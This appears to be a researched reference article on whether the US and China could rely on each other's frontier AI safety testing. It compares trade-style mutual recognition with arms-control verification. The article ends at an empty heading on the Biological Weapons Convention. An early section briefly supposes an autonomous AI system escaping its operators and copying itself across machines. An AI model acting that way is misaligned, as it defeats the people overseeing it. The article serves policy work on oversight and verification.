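# Mutual recognition or verification: can the United States and China rely on each other's frontier AI safety rules?

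## What is the difference between recognising a country's AI rules and verifying them?

Mutual recognition and verification are two ways for one government to rely on another's safety measures. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's approvals, tests or rules in place of its own. Governments on good terms use it to spare their companies a second round of testing. *Mutual recognition*, a guide from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, gives further examples of its use, including engineering degrees and investment funds. Verification means gathering evidence on whether another party keeps a commitment, without relying on its word. Its methods come largely from arms control, where each side had reason to fear that the other would cheat.

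The United States and China have to work out whether recognition, verification or a mix of the two suits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Any global approach to AI safety depends on these two countries, and each sees the other as the problem, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). They are at least talking. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

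### Why the risks cross borders

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), many of whose expert contributors come from Chinese companies and research institutes, defines frontier AI by capability. It sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, because the frontier moves as the technology does. The definition also covers agents built on these models, meaning systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little human intervention.

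The gravest dangers are that an AI system could help someone carry out biological or cyber attacks, or that humans could lose control of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats easier access to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as shared risks, extreme enough to motivate even rival powers to cooperate. The likelihood of such disasters is a separate question, and the World Internet Conference's experts concede that nobody understands well what could trigger them.

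A border would do little to contain the harms from frontier AI. A defective car mostly injures people in the country that allowed it on the road, but a model that can coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus threatens people wherever the virus spreads. Someone who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers may live in a different country from both the hospital and the developer. Borders also would not stop an autonomous system that escaped its operators and copied itself from machine to machine. Open-weight models are even harder to contain, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

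A government that distrusts a foreign car inspection can refuse to import the car, but banning a Chinese AI model from the American market would leave most of the dangers it poses in place. The United States therefore has an interest in the safety of Chinese models that no American company will ever buy, and China has the same interest in American models.

### A model passes its test in Shanghai

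Suppose a developer in Shanghai finishes a frontier model. A laboratory in the city carries out a safety assessment, which evaluates the model's dangers or safeguards, and the model passes. The developer releases the model after also meeting the requirements of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which registers public generative AI services and requires them to undergo security assessments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, receives a copy of the laboratory's report. The US government must now decide whether to rely on it.

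The United States could recognise China's result. Wright and Webb (2018) distinguish two forms of recognition in *Future trade with the EU*, a briefing for the British Parliament. In the broader form, two countries accept that each other's rules achieve the same outcome, even if the rules differ. Washington would then accept a model that met Chinese requirements as if it had met American ones.

The narrower form of mutual recognition covers only conformity assessment, which is testing, inspection or certification showing that a product meets a stated set of rules. Each country keeps its own rules and lets the other's laboratories test against them. A Shanghai laboratory would run an American test with an American pass mark, and the US government would accept its certificate. This works only if the US government has already written down the test and the pass mark.

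Most agreements use only the narrower form. Wright and Webb found few exceptions outside the European Union's single market, mainly an arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Countries that accept each other's rules outright usually run shared institutions to manage them. While negotiating its departure from the EU, Britain sought something close to outright acceptance for their future trade. The EU's negotiator, Michel Barnier, answered that without common supervision and a common court "there can be no mutual recognition of standards".

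Equivalence is a finding, often made by one government alone, that different foreign rules achieve the same result as domestic ones. Wright and Webb stress that the importing country makes this decision by itself and can withdraw it at any time. Under Article 2.7 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, members of the World Trade Organization must give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign product rules as equivalent, provided they are satisfied that those rules fulfil the objectives of their own. This duty is mild because each government judges for itself whether the condition is met. The treaty's definitions, which also appear in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, cover products and production methods but not services, so it may have little legal force over a model that runs on a server in China. Its wording is still a good guide to what a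 cautious importer wants to know.

MBIE describes a looser arrangement, in which a regulator uses a foreign regulator's work but still makes its own decision. Patent offices do this when they use another office's search and examination to speed up their own. In the Shanghai case, CAISI would read the laboratory's results, skip the tests it saw no need to repeat, and reach its own view of the model.

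### What verification would involve

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. By this definition, the Shanghai report gives Washington nothing to verify unless there is an agreement to check it against. If both governments had promised to block the release of any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, the report would be China's evidence that it had kept the promise, and American officials would look for evidence of their own.

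*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which takes a US–China agreement as its model case, sets the modest goal of making it hard to lie without getting caught. Verification cannot provide certainty. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that even after analysts have done their work, political leaders have to decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation.

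Verification methods differ most in how much access they need. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses to check an agreement from outside the other country's territory. Intrusive verification needs access to the other side's sites, staff, machines or confidential records. Arms control specialists place methods on a scale of intrusiveness, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, called unlimited on-site inspection "the most intrusive form of monitoring". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* applies this scale to AI, grouping its ten methods for finding forbidden training runs and hidden data centres into those that need little or no access, those that need the suspected country's approval, and those that depend on special rules for advanced hardware.

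A satellite is of limited use in checking the Shanghai report. It can photograph the data centre where the developer trained the model, but it cannot show how the model answered a question about anthrax or whether the laboratory's staff recorded the answer. To find out, American officials might ask to watch the test, read the raw logs or question the model themselves without its safeguards. Unless the developer had published the weights, each of these requests would need Chinese consent.

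Consent to inspections is hard to get because inspectors see more than they came to check. UNIDIR describes a partial remedy called managed access, in which the host covers equipment, switches off certain computers and keeps inspectors to agreed areas. AI developers have a particular reason to worry, because anyone who steals a copy of the file of trained parameters has the model.

### Four questions about the report

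Whichever route Washington takes, it needs answers to the same four questions about the Shanghai assessment:

1. Does it cover the risk?
2. Is the assessor competent?
3. Is the report honest?
4. Is the system in use the one assessed?

This list is original to this reference. No treaty or regulator uses it, though trade law deals with parts of it. All four answers have to be yes. For example, an honest report by a capable laboratory is useless to Washington if the laboratory studied the wrong danger.

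The question about coverage matters because the Shanghai laboratory might check whether the model leaks personal data and never ask it about viruses. Every line of the report could then be true, and Washington would have learned nothing about biological attack. Even two laboratories studying the same danger can disagree. The World Internet Conference points out that one model may yield different conclusions under different risk categories, benchmarks and red-team tasks (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). Its experts also want evaluators to separate what a model is capable of from the risk that remains once safeguards are on. A pass with safeguards on is weak evidence about the safety of a downloaded copy from which someone has removed them.

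Even if the laboratory did ask about viruses, it may have lacked a virologist who could tell a useful answer from a confident wrong one. In ordinary trade, under Article 6.1 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, governments may need to consult on the "adequate and enduring technical competence" of foreign testing bodies before accepting their results, and accreditation counts as a sign of that competence. Frontier AI has fewer established testers to accredit. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference studied, including the United States and China, fewer than 40 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits. Even skilled testers can fail if the developer restricts their access. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, relays an argument by Charnock and colleagues that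 such restrictions produce more false negatives, in which evaluators miss a real danger.

Even a competent laboratory might leave out an alarming result because the developer is its customer, or because officials want the model on the market. The World Internet Conference's experts warn that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's statements whether it has put its safeguards fully into practice, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise holds that developers' own reports do not replace external oversight. Trade law offers an importer some protection, since Article 5.3 of the technical barriers agreement leaves governments free to make reasonable spot checks on their own territory. This works for physical goods but offers less protection when the machines running the model are in Shanghai. Arms control specialists take dishonesty more seriously from the start.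 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* plans for states that might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

Finally, the model that the laboratory tested in March may not be the model that people use in June. The developer may have retrained it, connected it to new tools or loosened a safeguard. Manufacturers change their products too, and Article 5.2.7 of the trade agreement limits any new assessment to what is necessary to establish that the modified product still meets the rules. But a developer can change a hosted model overnight with no outward sign, and anyone can modify an open-weight one. For this reason, amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, a post by builders of verification tools, lists among the claims worth checking that a given set of computers is running a specific model that has passed certain evaluations.

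### Confidence or evidence

Under recognition, a country settles the four questions by trusting the foreign regulator. Before any particular model arrived, Washington would compare Chinese and American test requirements, examine how China accredits its laboratories, and confirm that Chinese officials punish false reports and order new tests when a developer changes a model. After that, it would accept each report from Shanghai without re-examining it. This takes little work once it is running, and developers deal with only one set of testers. The drawback is that a mistake about the regulator affects every model the regulator approves. MBIE accordingly advises that recognition requires a high level of trust in the other country's institutions and a continuing effort to coordinate policy. Washington would also need a Chinese institution it could trust. That might be CAC, but it could hardly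 be the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which is a network of research institutions and not a regulator, even though China presents it as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Verification answers these doubts with evidence that the doubter gathers. American testers would put their own questions about viruses to the Shanghai model and compare the answers with those in the report. They would also look for proof that the file on the developer's servers matches the one the laboratory tested. They would need access, and would have to repeat the work for each new model, but they would not need a good opinion of CAC. Their own competence would still matter, because they could miss a danger as easily as the laboratory could if they had too little time or too narrow a view. Verification would let them cooperate where confidence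 is missing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of cross-border risks on which the two countries can work together.

Governments can combine recognition and verification, and to some extent they always have. When trade officials accept foreign certificates, they rely on accreditation, which is itself a check on the laboratory. In Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed that each country keep its own AI safety rules, while an international body would bring the national authorities together and in time audit those rules across jurisdictions. The World Internet Conference suggests that countries first exchange methods and run joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results", with technical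 verification developing alongside.

In the Shanghai case, a mixture of recognition and verification could mean that CAISI accepts the laboratory's findings on data leaks and minor misuse without repeating the tests, repeats the biological tests itself, and asks for proof that the model has not changed since it was tested. The United States would then rely on Chinese testers where an error would do little harm, but use its own evidence where an error could start an epidemic.

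## How do allies come to trust each other's regulators?

Even close allies seldom accept each other's approvals without conditions. The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaidis calls this conditional acceptance managed mutual recognition. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes the arrangement as a transfer of authority from the country that buys a product to the country that makes it. In the Shanghai case, the United States would let Chinese officials decide whether the model was safe enough. The conditions determine how much authority a government gives up and whether it can take that authority back.

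### Managed mutual recognition

Negotiators can adjust four features of a recognition agreement. Prior conditions are what the two systems must have in common before recognition begins, such as equivalent safety standards or comparable ways of accrediting laboratories. Automaticity is how easily a product can enter the other country's market after that. For example, an importing country may accept foreign test data but keep the final approval for itself. Scope is the range of products, activities or customers that the agreement covers. Guarantees are the means by which partners, once recognition starts, monitor each other, settle disputes, make exceptions in single cases and, as a last resort, withdraw.

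Strength in one feature can make up for weakness in another. Countries whose systems do not yet match well can start with a narrow scope and widen it as cooperation improves. A government that doubts its partner therefore has options besides accepting or refusing.

Withdrawing recognition, which Nicolaidis and Shaffer call the "nuclear option", does not always work. They ask how Britain could in practice stop its citizens from watching foreign satellite television. Open-weight AI models raise the same difficulty.

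National officials run these arrangements jointly, without a world regulator, by announcing rule changes, exchanging information and meeting in committees. Private laboratories often do the testing, but governments are accountable for them. During the talks that led to the EU–US agreement of 1998, European officials doubted that the US government could vouch for American testing laboratories, which had no coordinated system of accreditation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now houses CAISI, responded by creating a programme to oversee the laboratories.

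Nicolaidis and Shaffer distinguish trust, a subjective relationship between particular people, from confidence, which comes from knowing how an institution works. Regulators gain this confidence through monitoring and long practice, and it carries less risk than trust. Managing recognition replaces some of the trust with confidence, but it cannot replace all of it, because the point of recognising a foreign regulator is to stop watching everything it does.

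### Verdier's conditions

Verdier (2011), in *Mutual Recognition in International Finance*, treats recognition between securities regulators as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating although both would do better by cooperating. Each country wants access to the other's market but would also like to avoid the cost of supervising its own firms properly. Cheating is hard to spot because an outsider can read a foreign law but cannot easily judge whether the officials who enforce it are expert, independent and motivated.

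Two governments without common institutions can make recognition work only under fairly narrow conditions. They need developed financial markets, similar regulatory aims and comparable resources for supervision and enforcement. Their regulators must share confidential files and help with each other's investigations far more than such agencies normally do. Enough firms must want access to the foreign market to give the agreement political support. Verdier doubts that a powerful country can use recognition to raise standards in a weaker one. He also thinks the necessary cooperation may be impossible if the foreign regulator lacks independence.

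The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried this kind of recognition in August 2008 with Australia, whose regulatory system was similar. Australian stock exchanges and brokers could apply to do business in the United States without full registration, though the brokers could deal only with financial institutions and very wealthy investors. Each regulator promised to warn the other of important rule changes, to hand over confidential records on request, and to review the comparison of their systems at least every five years. Either could leave on sixty days' notice. Then the financial crisis and a change of president turned the SEC's attention elsewhere, and by 2011 it had granted no exemptions under the agreement.

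The choice of Australia gives some support to the view that trust comes first. Verdier says the two sides relied less on formal comparison than on a general sense that the other had good reasons to keep its markets in order. He also says checking has limits, because careless supervision can stay hidden until the losses are catastrophic. The SEC mishandled warnings about the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and the inadequacy of Iceland's supervisor became clear only when the country's banks collapsed in 2008. An agreement between two regulators therefore depends heavily on the threat of cutting off access after a failure. With AI, that threat would offer little reassurance if the failure had already helped someone spread a dangerous virus.

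### The EU–US agreement of 1998

In 1998, after four years of negotiation, the European Union and the United States agreed to accept each other's testing, certification or inspections in six sectors. The agreement covered only conformity assessment. For example, a European laboratory could certify that a telephone met American requirements. Each sector had its own annex, with a trial period in which the regulators were supposed to gain confidence in each other. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) traces what became of the annexes.

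| Sector | US agency | Trial period | Outcome by 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | Federal Communications Commission | 24 months | Working since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) | Federal Communications Commission | 24 months | Working since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | 18 months | Worked from 2000 to 2006, then lapsed after the EU added noise and emissions rules |
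| Electrical safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | 24 months | Never worked |
| Medical devices | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 3 years, extended by 2 | Defunct from 2003 |
| Medicine factories | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 3 years | Never worked |

The two surviving annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had expected to help. Both dealt with relatively lightly regulated goods, and the market for telecoms equipment was becoming global, with international standards. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 laboratories for telecoms equipment and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. But these sectors also needed an agreement least. In 1998 the EU began letting telecoms manufacturers declare their own equipment compliant with its rules, which made approved laboratories much less important.

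The electrical safety annex failed because the two sides disagreed over who should check the laboratories. The EU forwarded applications from 15 member states without much review, most of them not in English. OSHA rejected some, insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, and in October 2000 began charging a fee. The annex had provided for OSHA to rely on European authorities for those visits, so the European Commission felt that the Americans had broken the agreement. American companies had little reason to press OSHA to give way, since they could already sell electrical goods in Europe on their own declaration.

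The FDA regulated more dangerous products. Before recognising a country's factory inspections, it wanted to study that country's laws and practices as well as the EU's, and to hold joint training and inspections. It complained that it had too little money for this work, and one official said it had refused to compromise its health mission "for balance of trade purposes". It had not finished when the trial period ended. Canada evaluated the same 15 national systems in less time, which suggests that reluctance, as well as workload, slowed the FDA down.

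Nicolaidis and Shaffer attribute part of the trouble to a split inside the US government. Trade officials pushed for the deal, but the FDA and OSHA had to carry it out and obstructed it where they believed it endangered their missions. A president who promised Beijing recognition could meet the same resistance from the officials who would have to rely on Chinese tests.

The European Commission concluded in 2004 that it should sign no more mutual recognition agreements with the United States unless the two sides had first aligned their rules. An agreement on marine equipment that year met this condition because both sides already followed International Maritime Organization rules for the 49 types of equipment it covered.

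The EU and the United States were allies throughout, so the alliance cannot explain why the telecoms annex worked and the medicines annex did not. The sectors differed in how dangerous the products were, how closely the two sides' standards matched, and how willing the responsible agency was to cooperate.

### Inspecting medicine factories

The two sides later tried again with medicine factories, and this time they examined each other's inspectors thoroughly before relying on them. Officials from both sides began assessing the two systems in May 2014, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *US and EU enter Mutual Recognition Agreement for drug manufacturing inspections*. The EU already audited its members' inspectorates to make sure they worked to the same standard. In September 2014 it invited the FDA to observe the audits, as the agency recounts in *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement: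 Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023).

FDA staff observed European auditors as they examined a country's inspectorate and followed its inspectors into factories. The auditors worked through 78 indicators based on those of an international network of more than 50 regulators, to which the FDA also belongs. The FDA then made its own assessment, reviewing the country's laws and conflict-of-interest policies, sample inspection reports, training records, operating procedures and inventory of factories. To count as "capable", an inspectorate needed legal powers, adequate resources, trained inspectors and an ethical way of handling conflicts of interest, but it did not have to copy American methods.

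These checks mainly addressed two of the four questions about the Shanghai report, whether the assessor is competent and whether the report is honest. Coverage was easier to settle than it would be for AI because the two sides already had what the FDA calls "essentially harmonized quality standards". The answer to the fourth question was never permanent because, as the FDA describes it, any inspection is a snapshot in time. Someone still had to visit the factories regularly.

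European officials assessed the FDA in turn. Britain's medicines regulator agreed in 2015 to lead their team, according to *MRA: FDA now recognizes EU Inspectorates in 8 of 28 countries*. In June 2017 the EU confirmed that the FDA could inspect factories to an equivalent standard, and recognition took effect on 1 November.

On that date the FDA accepted only eight inspectorates, those of Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, according to JD Supra's *FDA to rely on drug inspections*. It accepted the others as it finished assessing them. Germany's followed on 26 June 2019, and Slovakia's became the 28th and last on 11 July. That was four days before a deadline after which the agreement could have ended, though RAPS's *Germany joins EU US GMP mutual recognition pact* explains that the deadline allowed for some extension. The assessments took the FDA five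 years, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*, and ended twenty-one years after the first agreement.

Even then, the FDA recognised some EU authorities only in part. Its list of recognised authorities, *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, shows that it accepts Slovak inspections of human medicines only for certain active ingredients in drugs taken by mouth. It accepts Malta's inspections except for sterile, biological and highly potent products.

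The agreement also left out whole classes of product. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) lists human vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma, experimental medicines for trials, and advanced therapies. Regulators can choose to recognise inspections of some of these. The EU's agreement with Australia includes vaccines and stable plasma products, according to the agency's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*.

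For the products it covers, the EU–US agreement applies to routine factory inspections. The FDA still decides whether to approve a drug, and it does not automatically accept European inspections tied to a particular application. Each side may inspect factories in the other's territory at any time and decide how to respond to what inspectors find. Recognition lets the FDA send its inspectors to riskier factories elsewhere instead of to European ones that other inspectors have just visited.

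The EU and the United States added veterinary medicines to their mutual recognition agreement in May 2023, when the FDA accepted 16 national authorities. The FDA finished assessing the others on 29 May 2026. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in countries outside both the EU and the United States.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

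Under an aviation safety agreement in force since 2011, the EU and the United States each rely heavily on the other's work when certifying aircraft. This arrangement broke down for the Boeing 737 MAX. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had accepted the aircraft in 2017, relying heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had left much of the safety work to Boeing's own employees.

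Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. After the second crash, the FAA at first said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. China, which has its own aviation safety agreement with the United States, grounded it on 11 March. EASA did so the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

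EASA then told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself. It reviewed much more of the flight control system than MCAS, studied how pilots would cope with failures, and flew its own tests in September 2020. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, but EASA waited until January 2021 and set some of its own terms. For example, it let pilots silence a false stall warning and temporarily barred them from using the autopilot in certain high-precision landings.

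Despite years of close cooperation, EASA had not learned what was wrong with the 737 MAX, which fits Verdier's warning that a partner's failures may stay hidden until the damage is done. EASA could stop relying on its partner and re-examine the aircraft itself because it had kept its own engineers and test pilots, and because Boeing needed European approval and so had to give EASA the information it wanted. An American AI evaluator that had relied on Chinese tests for years might have neither the staff nor the access to do the same.

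The agreement itself survived. EASA withdrew its reliance on the FAA for one aircraft, and the two regulators went on working together on others.

### Where courts and close ties do some of the work

The EU's single market is the strongest example of countries recognising each other's rules without the importing country checking case by case. In its 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* ruling, the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for failing to meet German rules, because a label would protect consumers well enough. The Commission can take a member state to the court for refusing another's goods without good reason. A government that doubts its neighbours therefore has less need to monitor them itself.

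Besides relying on the court, each member state must approve and oversee the testing bodies on its territory and report its approvals to the Commission. National officials also meet regularly to compare how the system is working. The audits that the FDA watched were part of the same effort. EU countries sent auditors to each other's inspectorates even though they shared a court and medicines law.

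Australia and New Zealand have gone almost as far without a shared court. Under the Trans-Tasman arrangement, goods that can legally be sold in one country can generally be sold in the other, even if the rules differ. The two countries presume that their safety aims are equivalent and list the exceptions. Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute this to ties that few other pairs of countries have. The two share a common-law heritage and similar incomes, and their first preferential trade agreement dates from 1922. New Zealand also takes part in the councils through which Australia's states and federal government coordinate their rules. If one government temporarily bans a product, ministers decide on a common standard, and a two-thirds majority can bind them all.

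Both governments say that the arrangement depends on a high level of mutual trust. The two countries are close allies and recognise each other's rules for most goods, but their trust does not extend to many of the most dangerous ones. Medicines and other therapeutic goods, hazardous substances, road vehicles and gas appliances all started under special exemptions, which the governments made permanent in 2010.

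Trust does not guarantee mutual recognition. Canada and the United States had many of the same advantages as Australia and New Zealand, and each was the other's largest partner in goods trade, but they did not attempt mutual recognition when they negotiated free trade.

### Which comes first, trust or checking?

MBIE is right that recognition needs a high level of trust, but its advice doesn't explain where that trust comes from. Medicine inspections offer the best test, because the United States and the EU failed to make mutual recognition work in the years after 1998 and succeeded in 2019. By then, the FDA had gained a practical way to examine European inspectorates, by watching the EU's own audits. A 2012 law had also allowed it to exchange inspection reports containing trade secrets, provided that the foreign government could protect them. A closer alliance doesn't explain the change.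 The FDA came to rely on Slovak inspectors after it had examined their work, and only for the work it judged them able to do.

It may also have helped that the FDA had many factories to inspect outside Europe and the United States, which gave it a stronger reason to stop repeating European inspections. Some goodwill was also necessary from the start. The EU invited American officials to watch its audits and accepted that they might find fault. Over electrical safety, by contrast, the Commission had seen OSHA's demand to visit laboratories as a sign of bad faith. Checking seems to build trust when the host sees it as a route to recognition and expects the visitors to be satisfied in the end.

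The FDA spent five years assessing inspectorates in friendly countries, even though both sides had common manufacturing standards and the FDA could observe an existing system of audits. American officials would have little reason to accept the Shanghai laboratory's word without seeing at least as much of its work as the FDA saw in Slovakia.

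## How do rivals check each other under arms control?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements even though they had no shared court or common system of audits and each assumed that the other might cheat. For much of the Cold War, each side relied on what it could see from outside, and some arrangements had no agreed means of checking. Some later agreements depended on inspectors.

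### Agreements without inspectors

In the 1960s, American and Soviet forces harassed each other at sea, flying aircraft close past one another and bumping ships, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. They promised to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations, avoid manoeuvres in busy waters, and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance from what they were watching.

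The U.S.–Soviet incidents-at-sea treaty needed no inspectors, because a captain whose ship was nearly rammed saw the breach himself. Cheating also brought little advantage, and it endangered the offender's own crew. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed of the talks, which took two sessions of nine days, to their practical nature. Naval staffs conducted them and kept them away from political attention. FAS records that China and the United States signed a looser agreement in January 1998 to consult each other on military safety at sea.

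A related US–Russian agreement on dangerous military activities covers a problem closer to software. According to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016), a side that detects harmful interference with its command and control networks may tell the other. If the other side finds that its own activities are the cause, it must act quickly to stop them. The affected side can detect the interference but has to rely on the other to investigate itself, which takes more good faith than reporting a near-collision.

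The largest uninspected cuts came in 1991 and covered tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He intended to do so whether or not Moscow responded. On 5 October, Mikhail Gorbachev promised to eliminate Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and tactical missile warheads, and to remove tactical weapons from ships. Bidgood and Revill (2026) note in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* that no treaty made these cuts binding and that Moscow did not accept all of Bush's proposals.

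Each government wanted the cuts for its own reasons. A failed coup in August 1991 had made American officials worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow had a similar fear about weapons stationed in Central Asia and the Caucasus. A Soviet official also calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles. Some in the US Navy were already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships. If Moscow had cheated, Washington would mostly have lost weapons it no longer wanted, and it would still have had its long-range missiles.

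Good relations also helped. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in 1985 and invited Ronald Reagan to do the same, officials in Washington dismissed the offer as propaganda. They thought the Soviet Union had just finished a round of testing, and it could start again whenever it liked. In 1991 Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. Bidgood and Revill cannot say whether the personal approach, the friendlier relationship or the size of the cuts made the difference, and they warn against generalising from three cases. But they conclude that the other side will read such a gesture correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists.

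### Watching from outside

Governments used national technical means long before they had satellites. The Washington and London naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and the signatories checked one another through spies and newspapers. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that this was enough because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of one "from one source or another". The Admiralty could not detect a ship slightly over the permitted weight, but it thought a large excess would be obvious. The limits held back naval competition until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led both to abandon them.

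Nuclear missiles were harder to monitor before satellites could photograph them. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in 1972, the first from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites.

The SALT I text in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972) limited things that a satellite could count. Neither side could start building more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. At sea, the United States could have up to 710 missile launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950. Article V required each side to check the other by its own national technical means, and forbade it to interfere with the other's satellites or use "deliberate concealment measures". The ban on concealment did not require any change in existing construction practices,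 so a country that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so.

SALT I did not ban mobile land-based launchers, which satellites can easily lose track of. The United States wanted a ban but dropped the demand to get an agreement, stating only that deploying the launchers would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The two sides also could not agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile. They set up a joint commission for questions about compliance, limited the agreement to five years, and allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes the agreement as essentially a holding action while talks continued.

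### Letting inspectors in

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. Satellites could not verify compliance because these missiles were smaller than the ones in silos and their mobile launchers could move at night. The treaty's verification rules therefore went much further than those of earlier agreements.

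In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Moscow refused, believing that the inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials then realised they could not accept their own proposal, since Soviet inspectors could also have visited American plants working on radar and stealth aircraft. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

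In the second round, the Americans asked for less. They proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. They accepted that Moscow could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

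The two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by May 1991. Inspections continued until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and with no inspectors to send, Washington had to rely on its own intelligence. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Russia then said it would hold off deploying such missiles, a promise that had lapsed by March 2026. Dmitry Stefanovich, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks even this unverified promise somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe.

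New START, which came into force in 2011, combined several ways of looking. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. NTI's *The End of New START* lists the main checks:

- Each side regularly gave the other data on its forces and notified it of changes.
- It exhibited new types of weapon.
- It accepted short-notice inspections at its nuclear bases.
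- It promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means.

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the two sides made eighteen inspection visits a year, according to CFR's *Nukes Without Limits*. Inspectors already had the other side's declaration of what was at the base. They could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the hosts were allowed to cover first in a way that hid their design but not their number. Inspectors were not allowed to examine a warhead's workings or search undeclared places. Even so, the lead American negotiator, Rose Gottemoeller, described the two countries' deployments as "laid bare to the other side".

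The United States and Russia halted New START inspections during the pandemic, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. Putin later offered to keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments had reached no agreement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no negotiations under way.

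The last three years of New START, which passed without inspections, show what inspectors had added. American intelligence could still tell that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the limits. In its report for 2024, the State Department also judged that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, a finding that FAS's *The Aftermath* attributes to national technical means. But the United States could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to that limit, because it could observe the missiles from outside but needed inspectors at the base to count the warheads on them.

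Russia stopped the inspections over the war in Ukraine, not over anything an inspector had done. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 in response to arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to FAS. Chinese and American AI inspectors could likewise lose their access over a dispute unrelated to AI.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

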